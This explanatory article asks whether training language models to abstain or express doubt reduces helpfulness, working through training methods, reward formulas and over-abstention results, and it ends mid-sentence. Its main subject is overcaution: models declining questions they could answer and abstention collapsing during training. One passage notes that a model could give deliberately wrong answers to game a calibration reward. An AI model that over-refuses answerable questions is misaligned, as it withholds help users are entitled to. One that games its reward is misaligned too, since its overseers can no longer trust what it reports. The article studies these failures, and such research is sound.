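# Does teaching language models to abstain or admit uncertainty make them less helpful?

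## What does it mean for honesty to cost helpfulness?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn these models into assistants that answer questions, write code, summarise documents and draft letters. When a question falls outside what a model has learned, the model often produces a fluent, specific but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers.

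Part of the cause is how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" never earns a point, so a model that guesses scores higher over thousands of questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this scoring rewards unwarranted guessing and helps hallucinations persist. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the leading models of late 2025 typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when they were explicitly told to abstain if unsure and warned of severe penalties for errors.

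Researchers have therefore tried to train models to decline to answer, or express doubt, when they are likely to be wrong. Honesty training is any training with this aim. It relies mostly on two techniques.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples until its output resembles them. To teach abstention, researchers can replace the model's own wrong answers in that set with "I don't know".

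In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself rather than from example answers. A scoring rule or a second model gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When the reward comes from a model that has learned which answers people prefer, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Either technique changes the whole model, so teaching it to admit ignorance could make it less useful for everything else, such as writing emails and fixing code.

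### Abstention, doubt, honesty and truth

Abstention means declining to answer, wholly or in part, because the model does not know, as in "I don't know when that bridge opened." Hedging means giving an answer while stating doubt about it, as in "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not sure." *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), puts the two on one scale and counts stated doubt as a form of abstention. They are worth separating when asking whether honesty reduces helpfulness, because a hedged answer gives the user something to check and a full abstention does not.

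Wen and colleagues also use the word "abstention" for refusals on moral grounds. They list three reasons a model might decline: the question is ambiguous or has no answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or the answer would violate human values. When a model refuses for the third reason, as when it won't explain how to build a bomb, it may know the answer, and the dispute is over whether it should give it. The costs of such refusals are therefore a separate subject. Inside a model, however, the different kinds of abstention may not be fully separate. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of the internal activity behind abstention, warns that an intervention meant to reduce excessive abstention may also weaken safety refusals.

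Helpfulness is harder to define. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question as concisely and efficiently as possible. For example, if a user wants a letter of request cut to a hundred words, a helpful answer is a hundred-word letter that still makes the request. Experiments usually reduce helpfulness to a score, often from an LLM judge (a language model that rates other models' answers), and that score can differ from how much the answer helped the user.

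A model is honest when it says what it believes, with as much confidence as it has grounds for, and truthful when what it says is true. If its training data ends before an election and it names the old prime minister as the current one, it is honest but wrong. A model that has no idea when a bridge opened, but states "1932" as fact and happens to be right, is truthful without being honest. Askell and colleagues ask for calibration, meaning that a model claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. They also concede a weakness in their own test of honesty. Whether an answer is honest depends on what the answerer knows, and they didn't account for that in their test questions.

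Honesty in this sense applies only to sincere claims. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a persuasive essay or a role-played character does not break honesty norms, because both sides know the words do not express the model's own view. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, likewise lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article. So if honesty training makes a model's stories duller, that loss of helpfulness does not make the model more honest.

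### Three different costs

People who say that honesty training makes a model less helpful may have any of three losses in mind.

One way honesty training can make a model less helpful is over-abstention, which means declining a question the model could have answered correctly. For example, suppose a user asks what temperature the middle of a roast chicken should reach. Before training, the model would have given the right figure nine times out of ten. After training, it replies that it isn't sure and suggests a cookbook. Researchers can count these cases by asking the model the same questions before and after training.

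Training a model to abstain can also make it worse at tasks where nothing calls for abstention, an effect called spillover. For example, a user might paste in an email to a landlord and ask for a shorter version. The email contains everything the model needs. If the trained model leaves out the date the boiler broke, or writes stiffer prose than it did before, the training has made it worse at editing. Counting "I don't know" replies would not detect this, so someone has to compare the emails the model writes before and after training.

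Another possibility is a scoring penalty, where a response gets a lower score for expressing doubt even though the work is equally good. Suppose two models translate a menu into exactly the same English, and one adds that it is unsure about the name of a fish. A rater who prefers the cleaner reply would record a loss of helpfulness. We can test for this penalty by taking a single answer, adding or removing the expression of doubt, and checking whether the score changes.

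Raters are sometimes right to penalise a hedge. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello". An MD5 hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and this one appears all over the web. A reply that gives the right string but opens with "If I remember correctly" is marked as having minor issues, because the doubt serves no purpose. In another example, a user asks for a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line. The model may well miscount, so the approved reply adds a note that the user may want to double-check the syllables, and the reply without the note counts as a violation. A rater who marks down that note is penalising useful information.

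These losses can also occur together. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which fully fine-tuned models refused too many questions and also forgot general skills. A drop in an overall helpfulness score doesn't reveal which loss occurred, and each has a different remedy. Withheld answers call for a better estimate of what the model knows, spillover into general skills calls for gentler training, and an undeserved scoring penalty calls for a better rater.

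### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss in other abilities caused by training a model towards a desired behaviour an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it, for safety training, as a subtraction:

$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\text{model before}) - \Phi(\text{model after})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's score on a set of general tests. A negative result is a bonus.

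Askell and colleagues measured something close to this in 2021. They wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, treated these as separate criteria, and wrote that the best behaviour would involve a compromise between them. As a mild intervention, they placed fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words, before each request. In these conversations an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They then compared models with and without this prompt. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models do worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), do better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting affected scores much more.

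The prompt did not specifically teach abstention, and the researchers cautioned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance. Their result is relevant to honesty training mainly because it shows that an intervention can improve performance, and that its effect can differ between models and between tests.

Later work suggests the same. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on one 4-billion-parameter model after training on synthetic preferences. The model stayed within five points of its original performance at extracting information, got slightly worse at producing a structured data format, and got much worse at a routing task. One small model is weak evidence for a general pattern, but the result is reason to distrust an average over tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the alignment tax measure several distinct trade-offs, and recommends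 measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

The measured tax of honesty training depends heavily on the choice of $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ counts right answers to factual questions, the tax consists largely of withheld answers. If $\Phi$ is the share of programs that run correctly, the tax can include spillover. If $\Phi$ is a rater's preference, a scoring penalty can create a tax even where the model's work is unchanged.

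### When "I don't know" is the helpful answer

Honesty and helpfulness do pull apart in ordinary speech. Asked the time at 3.28, many people say half past three, which is false and perfectly useful; to somebody setting a watch they give the exact minute. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, turned this conflict into a formula. A speaker becomes more likely to choose a statement the higher its value:

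$$U = \lambda \cdot U_{\text{helpfulness}} + (1-\lambda) \cdot U_{\text{honesty}}$$

The honesty term is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The helpfulness term is the reward a listener can expect from acting on the statement. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only honesty counts, to 1, where only helpfulness counts.

To estimate $\lambda$, Liu and colleagues had language models act as guides to tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's tastiness is the sum of points for its colour and its pattern. The tourist must choose one of three mushrooms, doesn't know the points, and hears one statement from the guide. Suppose spots are worth +1, red is worth 0, and the best mushroom on offer is red with spots. "Spots are +1" is true and helpful. "Spots are +2" is false but also helpful, because it leads the tourist to the same mushroom. "Red is 0" is true but unhelpful.

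Under the formula, a speaker favours a helpful falsehood over a true statement only if the falsehood adds more than $2(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ points to the tourist's expected reward. GPT-4's fitted $\lambda$ was 0.35, so the falsehood must add more than about 3.7 points. For the chat version of LLaMA 2, prompted to reason before answering, $\lambda$ was 0.90, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2 points.

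Even in this set-up, the conflict was often avoidable. With thirty statements to choose from, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always chose a true one, and generally a helpful one. Liu and colleagues also compared two pairs of models before and after RLHF, and in both pairs the training raised both truthfulness and helpfulness. The hard conflicts came in a later experiment, where the model could only make one given statement or stay silent.

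The formula also leaves out the situation that honesty training is for, in which a model abstains because it doesn't know the answer. In the formula, honesty means that the statement is true, which is truthfulness in the sense given earlier. The guide can weigh truth against usefulness because it knows the points for every colour and pattern, but a model that lacks the relevant facts can't make that trade-off.

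In that situation, there is a good case that honesty and helpfulness do not conflict, which Askell and colleagues make in an appendix to the same paper that lists them separately. They argue that people value honesty, so being honest with a user is part of serving that user's interests, and a conflict between the criteria within one person's interests is "merely superficial". They kept honesty on the list because it seemed important enough to deserve its own attention. OpenAI ranks outcomes in a similar spirit, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", which a model is unlikely to have memorised, the approved reply is "I'm not sure", with a pointer to a tool for computing it.

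In its constitution, Anthropic rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. It also considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone.

These positions are compatible once the cost of a wrong answer enters the calculation. Let a right answer be worth 1 to the user, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost $c$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when

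$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For a pub quiz with no penalty for errors, $c$ is 0 and any guess is worth making. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer when its answer is more likely right than wrong. For the dose of a medicine, $c$ might be 9 or more, and then an answer with an 85% chance of being right does more harm than good on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, proposes that test instructions state how confident the model must be to answer. The harm from a mistake also depends on how easily the user can catch it. A wrong line of code that crashes at once may waste a minute, while a wrong date in a printed programme reaches everyone who gets a copy.

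OpenAI published figures showing that abstaining more often can be worthwhile even if wrong answers do little harm. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model was two points more accurate, but with the values above, the newer one scores higher overall if the harm from a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the value of a right one. If each abstention also does harm equal to a tenth of that value, the threshold rises to about 14%. These are two different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of honesty training, but the same calculation would work for one model before and after training.

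The best argument for hedging is that the user usually knows $c$, information the model seldom has. Given the answer "I think it's 1932," a quiz player can write the year down and a historian can check the archive. Hedging works only if it distinguishes less reliable answers from more reliable ones. If every answer comes with the same "I'm not sure," neither user can tell which ones to check.

A high penalty for errors can justify withholding some correct answers, because the same caution also blocks wrong ones. This reasoning doesn't justify spillover. The landlord's email contained no question that the model might have got wrong, so making it clumsier prevents no errors, whatever the value of $c$.

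## How are language models taught to abstain or to express doubt?

Whether a model should answer a question depends on its chance of being right, which researchers can't observe directly. A list of everything in its training data wouldn't show what it knows, because a model doesn't memorise all of it. A model may also answer a question correctly and then fail when someone words it differently, as Yang, Chern and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023). Researchers therefore estimate what a model knows by asking it the same question several times and counting the right answers.

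### Estimating what a model knows

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it draws words in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose researchers ask a model ten times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. It answers 1934 five times, 1932 three times and 1930 twice. The right answer is 1932, so the model's expected accuracy on this question is 0.3. For $k$ sampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to a question $q$, the estimate is

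$$\text{expected accuracy}(q) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[r_i \text{ is correct}]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To build training data, researchers often turn this number into a label, "known" or "unknown", with very different cutoffs. Yang and colleagues take ten samples and call a question known if at least one is right, so a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of being labeled known. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) take 256 samples and call a question unknown only if every one is wrong. Even a question that the model gets right 1% of the time then has about a 92% chance of being labeled known.

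Counting right answers also requires a reference answer for every question, which is expensive to collect. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, avoid much of this expense by using self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the model's answer at temperature 0. If that answer is 1934, self-consistency on the bridge question is 0.5, even though 1934 is wrong. Across their data, self-consistency overstated the models' accuracy but correlated closely with it. Ni and colleagues first trained models to predict self-consistency on more than 560,000 questions, then corrected the predictions using 1,000 questions with graded answers. This worked about 98% as well as training on graded answers to all of the questions.

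### Three ways to use the same ten answers

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of LLaMA 2 on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They drew the questions from a pool in which the model had answered half correctly at temperature 0 and half incorrectly, so that the fine-tuned model would refuse neither too often nor too rarely. They compared three ways of turning the model's sampled answers into training examples.

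The first method, ABSOLUTE, uses the threshold of 0.1. If the model's expected accuracy on a question is at least 0.1, the training example is one of the model's own correct answers, picked at random. Otherwise, the example is a fixed reply: "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." The model got the bridge question wrong in seven of its ten attempts, but this still meets the threshold, so it learns to answer 1932 without expressing doubt.

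CONFIDENCE uses the same threshold but adds a statement of confidence before the answer to each known question. In the numerical version, the reply to the bridge question begins "I'm only about 30% confident". The verbal version, CONFIDENCE-VERB, uses five phrases, from the weakener "I'm really not sure about this, but" to the strengthener "I'm absolutely certain that". The reply to an unknown question is still an apology with no answer.

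MULTISAMPLE uses no threshold and keeps each correct sample as a training example, replacing each wrong one with an apology. The bridge question becomes ten examples, three with the answer 1932 and seven with an apology. The training set is ten times as large as with the other methods.

The training examples for three questions of different difficulty show how the methods diverge:

| Right answers out of ten | ABSOLUTE | CONFIDENCE-VERB | MULTISAMPLE |
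|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Apology | Apology | Ten apologies |
| 3 | Plain answer | Answer after a doubtful phrase | Three answers, seven apologies |
| 9 | Plain answer | Answer after a confident phrase | Nine answers, one apology |

By the break-even rule, a permissive threshold of 0.1 suits a user for whom a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. Yang and colleagues found that raising the threshold made the model more reliable but less likely to answer.

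MULTISAMPLE should be more cautious than ABSOLUTE, although nobody sets its threshold directly. Fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce the mix of replies in its examples. Yang and colleagues tested the model at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely reply, so it should tend to apologize once more than about half of the samples are wrong. In their tests on trivia questions, MULTISAMPLE did withhold more answers than ABSOLUTE.

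### R-Tuning puts the doubt after the answer

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) use a simpler test of knowledge in *R-Tuning*. They ask the model each training question once and compare its prediction with the reference answer. Questions where the two match go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.

Examples in both sets give the reference answer, then the follow-up question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure". If the model's single attempt at the bridge question was 1934, the training example for that question gives 1932 as the answer and ends with "I am unsure". When the model is in use, it writes an answer, and the software then adds the follow-up question for the model to complete.

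R-Tuning thus trains a model to write answers that it failed to produce itself, whereas ABSOLUTE and CONFIDENCE use only correct answers that the model has already given. There is some evidence that R-Tuning's approach is risky. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model on reference answers to the questions it didn't know, without the expressions of doubt that R-Tuning adds. Its accuracy on a set of easy questions was about nine points lower than that of the original model when told it could admit ignorance. They suspect that such training teaches a model to make things up.

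A second version of R-Tuning needs no reference answers to decide which questions are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues sample ten answers and compute their entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of samples giving answer $j$. The ten answers to the bridge question, split five, three and two, have an entropy of about 1.03. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones about 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy are labelled "I am unsure", and the rest "I am sure". A question is therefore labelled "I am sure" even if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Half the training set is also marked uncertain however much the model knows.

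Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Later papers often call this harsher variant R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues, for example, use the name for a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to every question it got wrong 256 times.

### Rewards that make wrong answers costly

Reinforcement learning has no target replies to imitate, so the reward has to make abstention worthwhile in the right cases. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a ternary reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer.

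A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average by answering. This is the break-even calculation for users, with the training penalty $\lambda$ in place of the real harm $c$, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A developer who knows roughly how much harm a wrong answer does can set $\lambda$ to match.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer only if $p$ exceeds | Average reward for answering at $p = 0.7$ |
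|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

A plain right-or-wrong reward, like a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", never scores a guess below an abstention, because answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. If wrong answers carry a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns about −0.99 on average. Wei and colleagues trained models with both kinds of reward, and the right-or-wrong version quickly drove abstention to nearly zero.

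Wei and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group has two replies, an abstention and a wrong answer. The right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. With a ternary reward and $\lambda = 1$, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer −1. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so training shifts the model towards abstaining.

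Developers can also move the confidence threshold for answering by changing the reward for abstaining, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) does. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for $r$, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As intended, their models abstained more often as $r$ increased, on 15%, 24% and 34% of a set of factual questions. The researchers preferred the neutral value of 0.

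Two methods from 2026 change the reward from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, estimates the model's accuracy on each question before abstention training begins, then sets the reward for abstaining at roughly one minus that estimate. On the bridge question, the reward would be about 0.7 for abstaining, compared with an average of 0.3 for answering. The method also adjusts the reward if the model starts refusing too much or too little. *TIAR* (2026) similarly gives a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions, based on the results of the current group of answers. In both methods the break-even point stays at or near one half. The main change is that the rewards for answering and abstaining differ more on clearly easy or clearly hard questions, which gives the model a stronger signal.

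### When training overshoots

The threshold describes the best policy under a given reward, but training doesn't always reach that policy. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. With $\lambda = 10$, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at around step 80 of training, but on only about 10% by step 300. With $\lambda = 20$, it eventually abstained on everything.

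*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of collapse the "abstention trap" and reports it even with $\lambda = 1$. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention earns the higher reward in these groups, so the model shifts towards it. Once the model abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

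Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of why a model may not recover. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which ought to act as an anchor. Let $a$ be the probability of answering, $v$ the internal score that determines it, and $v_0$ that score's original value. The push on $v$ is proportional to

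$$a(1-a)\,[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,]$$

where $m$ is the average gain from answering and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both terms. At $a = 0.5$ it equals 0.25, and at $a = 0.001$ it is about 250 times smaller. As the model stops answering, the reward for answering and the pull of the anchor fade together.

This alone wouldn't make a model abstain on questions it can answer, since it is rewarded for answering those. But if the model uses the same mechanism to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, and answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions can make it less likely to answer the easy ones too.

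Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 500 held-out questions of a kind it could reliably answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed by step ten, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The experiments don't show how often ordinary training would fail this way, because they used short factual questions, a mix of easy and hard ones chosen to produce the effect, and models that had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token (the first piece of text they write).

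GRPO adds a further problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty. Consider a group of four replies with three abstentions and one wrong answer. The average reward is $-\lambda/4$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{3}/4$, so the advantage of the wrong answer is

$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/4}{\lambda\sqrt{3}/4} = -\sqrt{3}$$

The result is the same whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 9. If the lone answer had been right, its advantage would have been $+\sqrt{3}$. Once answers become this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, even if the developer wanted it to answer only when it was at least 90% confident. This problem doesn't affect Wei and colleagues' design because they used $\lambda = 1$, where the intended threshold is one half.

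Researchers have proposed two different repairs. In the first, Gao and colleagues still train the model to abstain, but check at every training step whether it can answer each question. If any answer in a group of the model's attempts is correct, the question counts as known, and abstaining gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining gets a reward of +1. This resembles ABSOLUTE's one-in-ten rule, reapplied as the model changes. To avoid the trap, they first train on part of the data with a simple right-or-wrong reward, then introduce the full scheme.

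Che and colleagues would have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. The reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes the average reward highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. Without the first term, a model with a 30% chance could report 0.3 and earn 0.79 on average, or give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0 and earn 1. Che and colleagues show that setting $\alpha$ above 1 always makes accuracy worth improving.

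Software then withholds answers below a chosen confidence, perhaps 50% for a quiz and 90% for a medical question. The same model can serve both, which is difficult with a ternary reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports training one model on mathematics problems with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in each prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty. In testing their alternative, Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test whether the model could state it in words.

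### What the user sees

These methods change replies in different ways, so they could reduce helpfulness in different ways. With ABSOLUTE, MULTISAMPLE and the ternary reward, the model gives either an ordinary answer or no answer. The most visible drawback is over-abstention. When the model does answer, it adds no doubt that a judge could penalise.

CONFIDENCE changes the answers themselves, so that even when a model gets a question right ten times out of ten, its reply opens with a statement of certainty. If that habit spread to other work, a shortened email to a landlord might begin with "I'm fairly confident that", and a judge could reasonably mark it down. Counting abstentions would miss this problem. Yang and colleagues' software searches for phrases such as "I apologize" and "not familiar with", so it would count an answer that begins "I'm really not sure about this" as an ordinary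 answer.

A model trained with R-Tuning expresses doubt after its answer, in reply to a separate question. In Ni and colleagues' method, a small component added to the model's last layer produces a confidence score before the model writes anything. An application could show the doubt, hide it or use it to trigger a web search. The judge's score may therefore depend on which part of the output the researchers show the judge.

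Some replies fall between an answer and an abstention. Yang and colleagues asked a trained model whether Thomas Edison, "who invented the lightbulb", was afraid of the dark. The model said it couldn't answer, then explained that Edison is credited with the first commercially practical bulb and that no record shows he feared the dark. Searching for phrases like "I can't answer" would count this reply as an abstention, though the user learned something from it. In longer work, a model can add a note about its uncertainty at the end, or leave out only the parts it is likely to get wrong.

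Spillover is harder to predict from the training examples. Yang and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters, so training on trivia could affect how it writes an email. Ni and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained only small added modules, to protect the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues' training prompts may also have limited spillover, because each included an instruction that it was fine to admit not knowing. A model could learn to abstain mainly when it sees that instruction, and still shorten an email as it did before.

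## How many correct answers does a model give up when it learns to abstain?

When a model abstains, researchers can't tell whether it would have answered correctly, so they measure over-abstention by comparing its replies to each question before and after training.

### Counting the withheld answers

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 trivia questions right before honesty training and 30 wrong. After training, its replies look like this:

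| | Right after | Wrong after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right before | 60 | 3 | 7 |
| 30 wrong before | 2 | 7 | 21 |

Yang and colleagues calculate two scores from counts like these. The over-conservativeness score is the share of previously right answers that turn into abstentions:

$$\frac{7}{60+3+7} = 10\%$$

The prudence score looks at the questions that the model fails to answer correctly both before and after training. It is the share of these on which the trained model abstains:

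$$\frac{21}{7+21} = 75\%$$

A model that never abstains scores 0 on both.

Accuracy in this example falls from 70 to 62. The model withholds seven right answers, gets three questions wrong that it used to get right, and gains two new right answers. Wrong answers fall from 30 to 10. The training therefore loses 8 right answers and avoids 20 wrong ones, or 0.4 right answers lost per wrong answer avoided. It is worthwhile when $c$, the relative penalty for a wrong answer, is above 0.4.

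Random abstention is a baseline for judging how many right answers a model loses for each wrong answer it avoids. If software randomly discarded 20 of the untrained model's 100 answers, it would discard 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, or 2.3 right answers for each wrong one. Training that teaches a model anything about the limits of its knowledge should achieve a lower ratio. The random ratio rises to 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time, so careless abstention does the most damage to models that are already good.

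### Fine-tuning results from 2023

Yang and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2 on TriviaQA questions outside its training set:

| Model | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Untrained, told it may admit ignorance | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
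| MULTISAMPLE | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

With MULTISAMPLE, the most cautious method, the model withheld 15.9% of its right answers, or about 12 for every 100 questions, but accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. Part of the difference may come from questions that the model got right only after training. Another part arises because a reply that apologizes but still contains the right answer counts as both an abstention and a correct answer.

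Because of this double counting, the over-conservativeness score overstates what the user loses. Yang and colleagues had the model write 1,000 simple questions and kept only those it could answer. After MULTISAMPLE training, its over-conservativeness on these questions was 9.4%, yet its accuracy was still 96.2%. The model could already answer all of them before training, so newly gained answers can't explain the gap, and more than half of the supposed abstentions must have included the right answer.

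The table also shows that some of the caution comes from the prompt. Telling the untrained model that it could admit ignorance lowered its accuracy by nine points. The trained models got the same instruction, and all of them were more accurate than the untrained model with it. The difference was larger for the 7-billion-parameter version, which withheld 37% of its right answers with the instruction alone and 11% after CONFIDENCE-VERB training. The 70-billion-parameter version withheld 6.5% after the same training.

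Over-abstention was higher on Non-AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with one clear answer each, than on TriviaQA. The model trained with MULTISAMPLE withheld 24.4% of its right answers, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. The untrained model got only about half of these questions right, so it was probably less confident in many of its right answers than it was on TriviaQA.

The worst result came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and professional subjects. After training on trivia alone, the MULTISAMPLE model rarely abstained on MMLU. Yang and colleagues then added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 trivia questions in the training set. The share of right answers the model withheld (over-conservativeness) rose from 4.2% to 44.6%, and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. CONFIDENCE-VERB, trained with the same 284 questions added, withheld only 5.3% of its right answers. The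 damage therefore came from combining the new questions with MULTISAMPLE's way of labelling them.

Accuracy fell by 16 points in that experiment, but Yang and colleagues' overall honesty score rose by more than 14 points because prudence climbed from 9.5% to 79.0%. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness, so a reader who saw only that score would see an improvement and miss the loss of accuracy.

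### Why models decline questions they can answer

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, studied the simplest form of abstention training, which replaces the model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and leaves the rest unchanged. On TriviaQA, it reduced the right answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 66.8% to 45.4% and its wrong answers from 33.2% to 13.2%. The model lost about 1.1 right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary answers, without abstentions, also lowered its right answers, to 55.0%, so over-abstention doesn't explain all of the loss.

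Zhu and colleagues propose two causes of over-abstention, one of which they call static conflict. A model represents each question internally as a long list of numbers, and similar questions get similar lists. Suppose a model gives the correct opening date for the Golden Gate Bridge but the wrong one for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. It is then trained to answer the first question and to say "I don't know" to the second. Because it represents the two questions almost identically, it may learn to decline both.

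Zhu and colleagues compared the representations of questions with opposite labels and found many pairs that nearly matched. To address this, they consider how consistent the model's answers are as well as whether they are right. They keep the right answers that the model gives most consistently, relabel the wrong answers that it gives least consistently, and drop the cases in between.

The other proposed cause, dynamic conflict, arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. A model may become able to answer the Sydney question halfway through training, but the label for that question is still "I don't know". To look for this effect, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Afterwards, the model gave the right option a higher probability on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had originally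 been below one half.

The 69% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts even a tiny rise that leaves the answer wrong. The same test on TriviaQA measured the share of right answers in ten samples. Between 12% and 23% of the initially weak questions improved, depending on how many examples the brief training used. Dynamic conflict may therefore matter less for open-ended questions than for multiple choice.

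Their full method, CRaFT, applies the consistency rule and also drops wrong answers that improve during the brief training. Zhu and colleagues designed it to reduce over-abstention, yet it produced fewer right answers than the simple recipe in seven of eight comparisons. The largest drop was on MMLU with Llama 3:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
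| Simple recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless rate CRaFT much higher, at 34.0 against 20.4, on a measure they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it through the area of a triangle, but it simplifies to

$$\text{score} = R - \frac{R_0}{W_0}\,W$$

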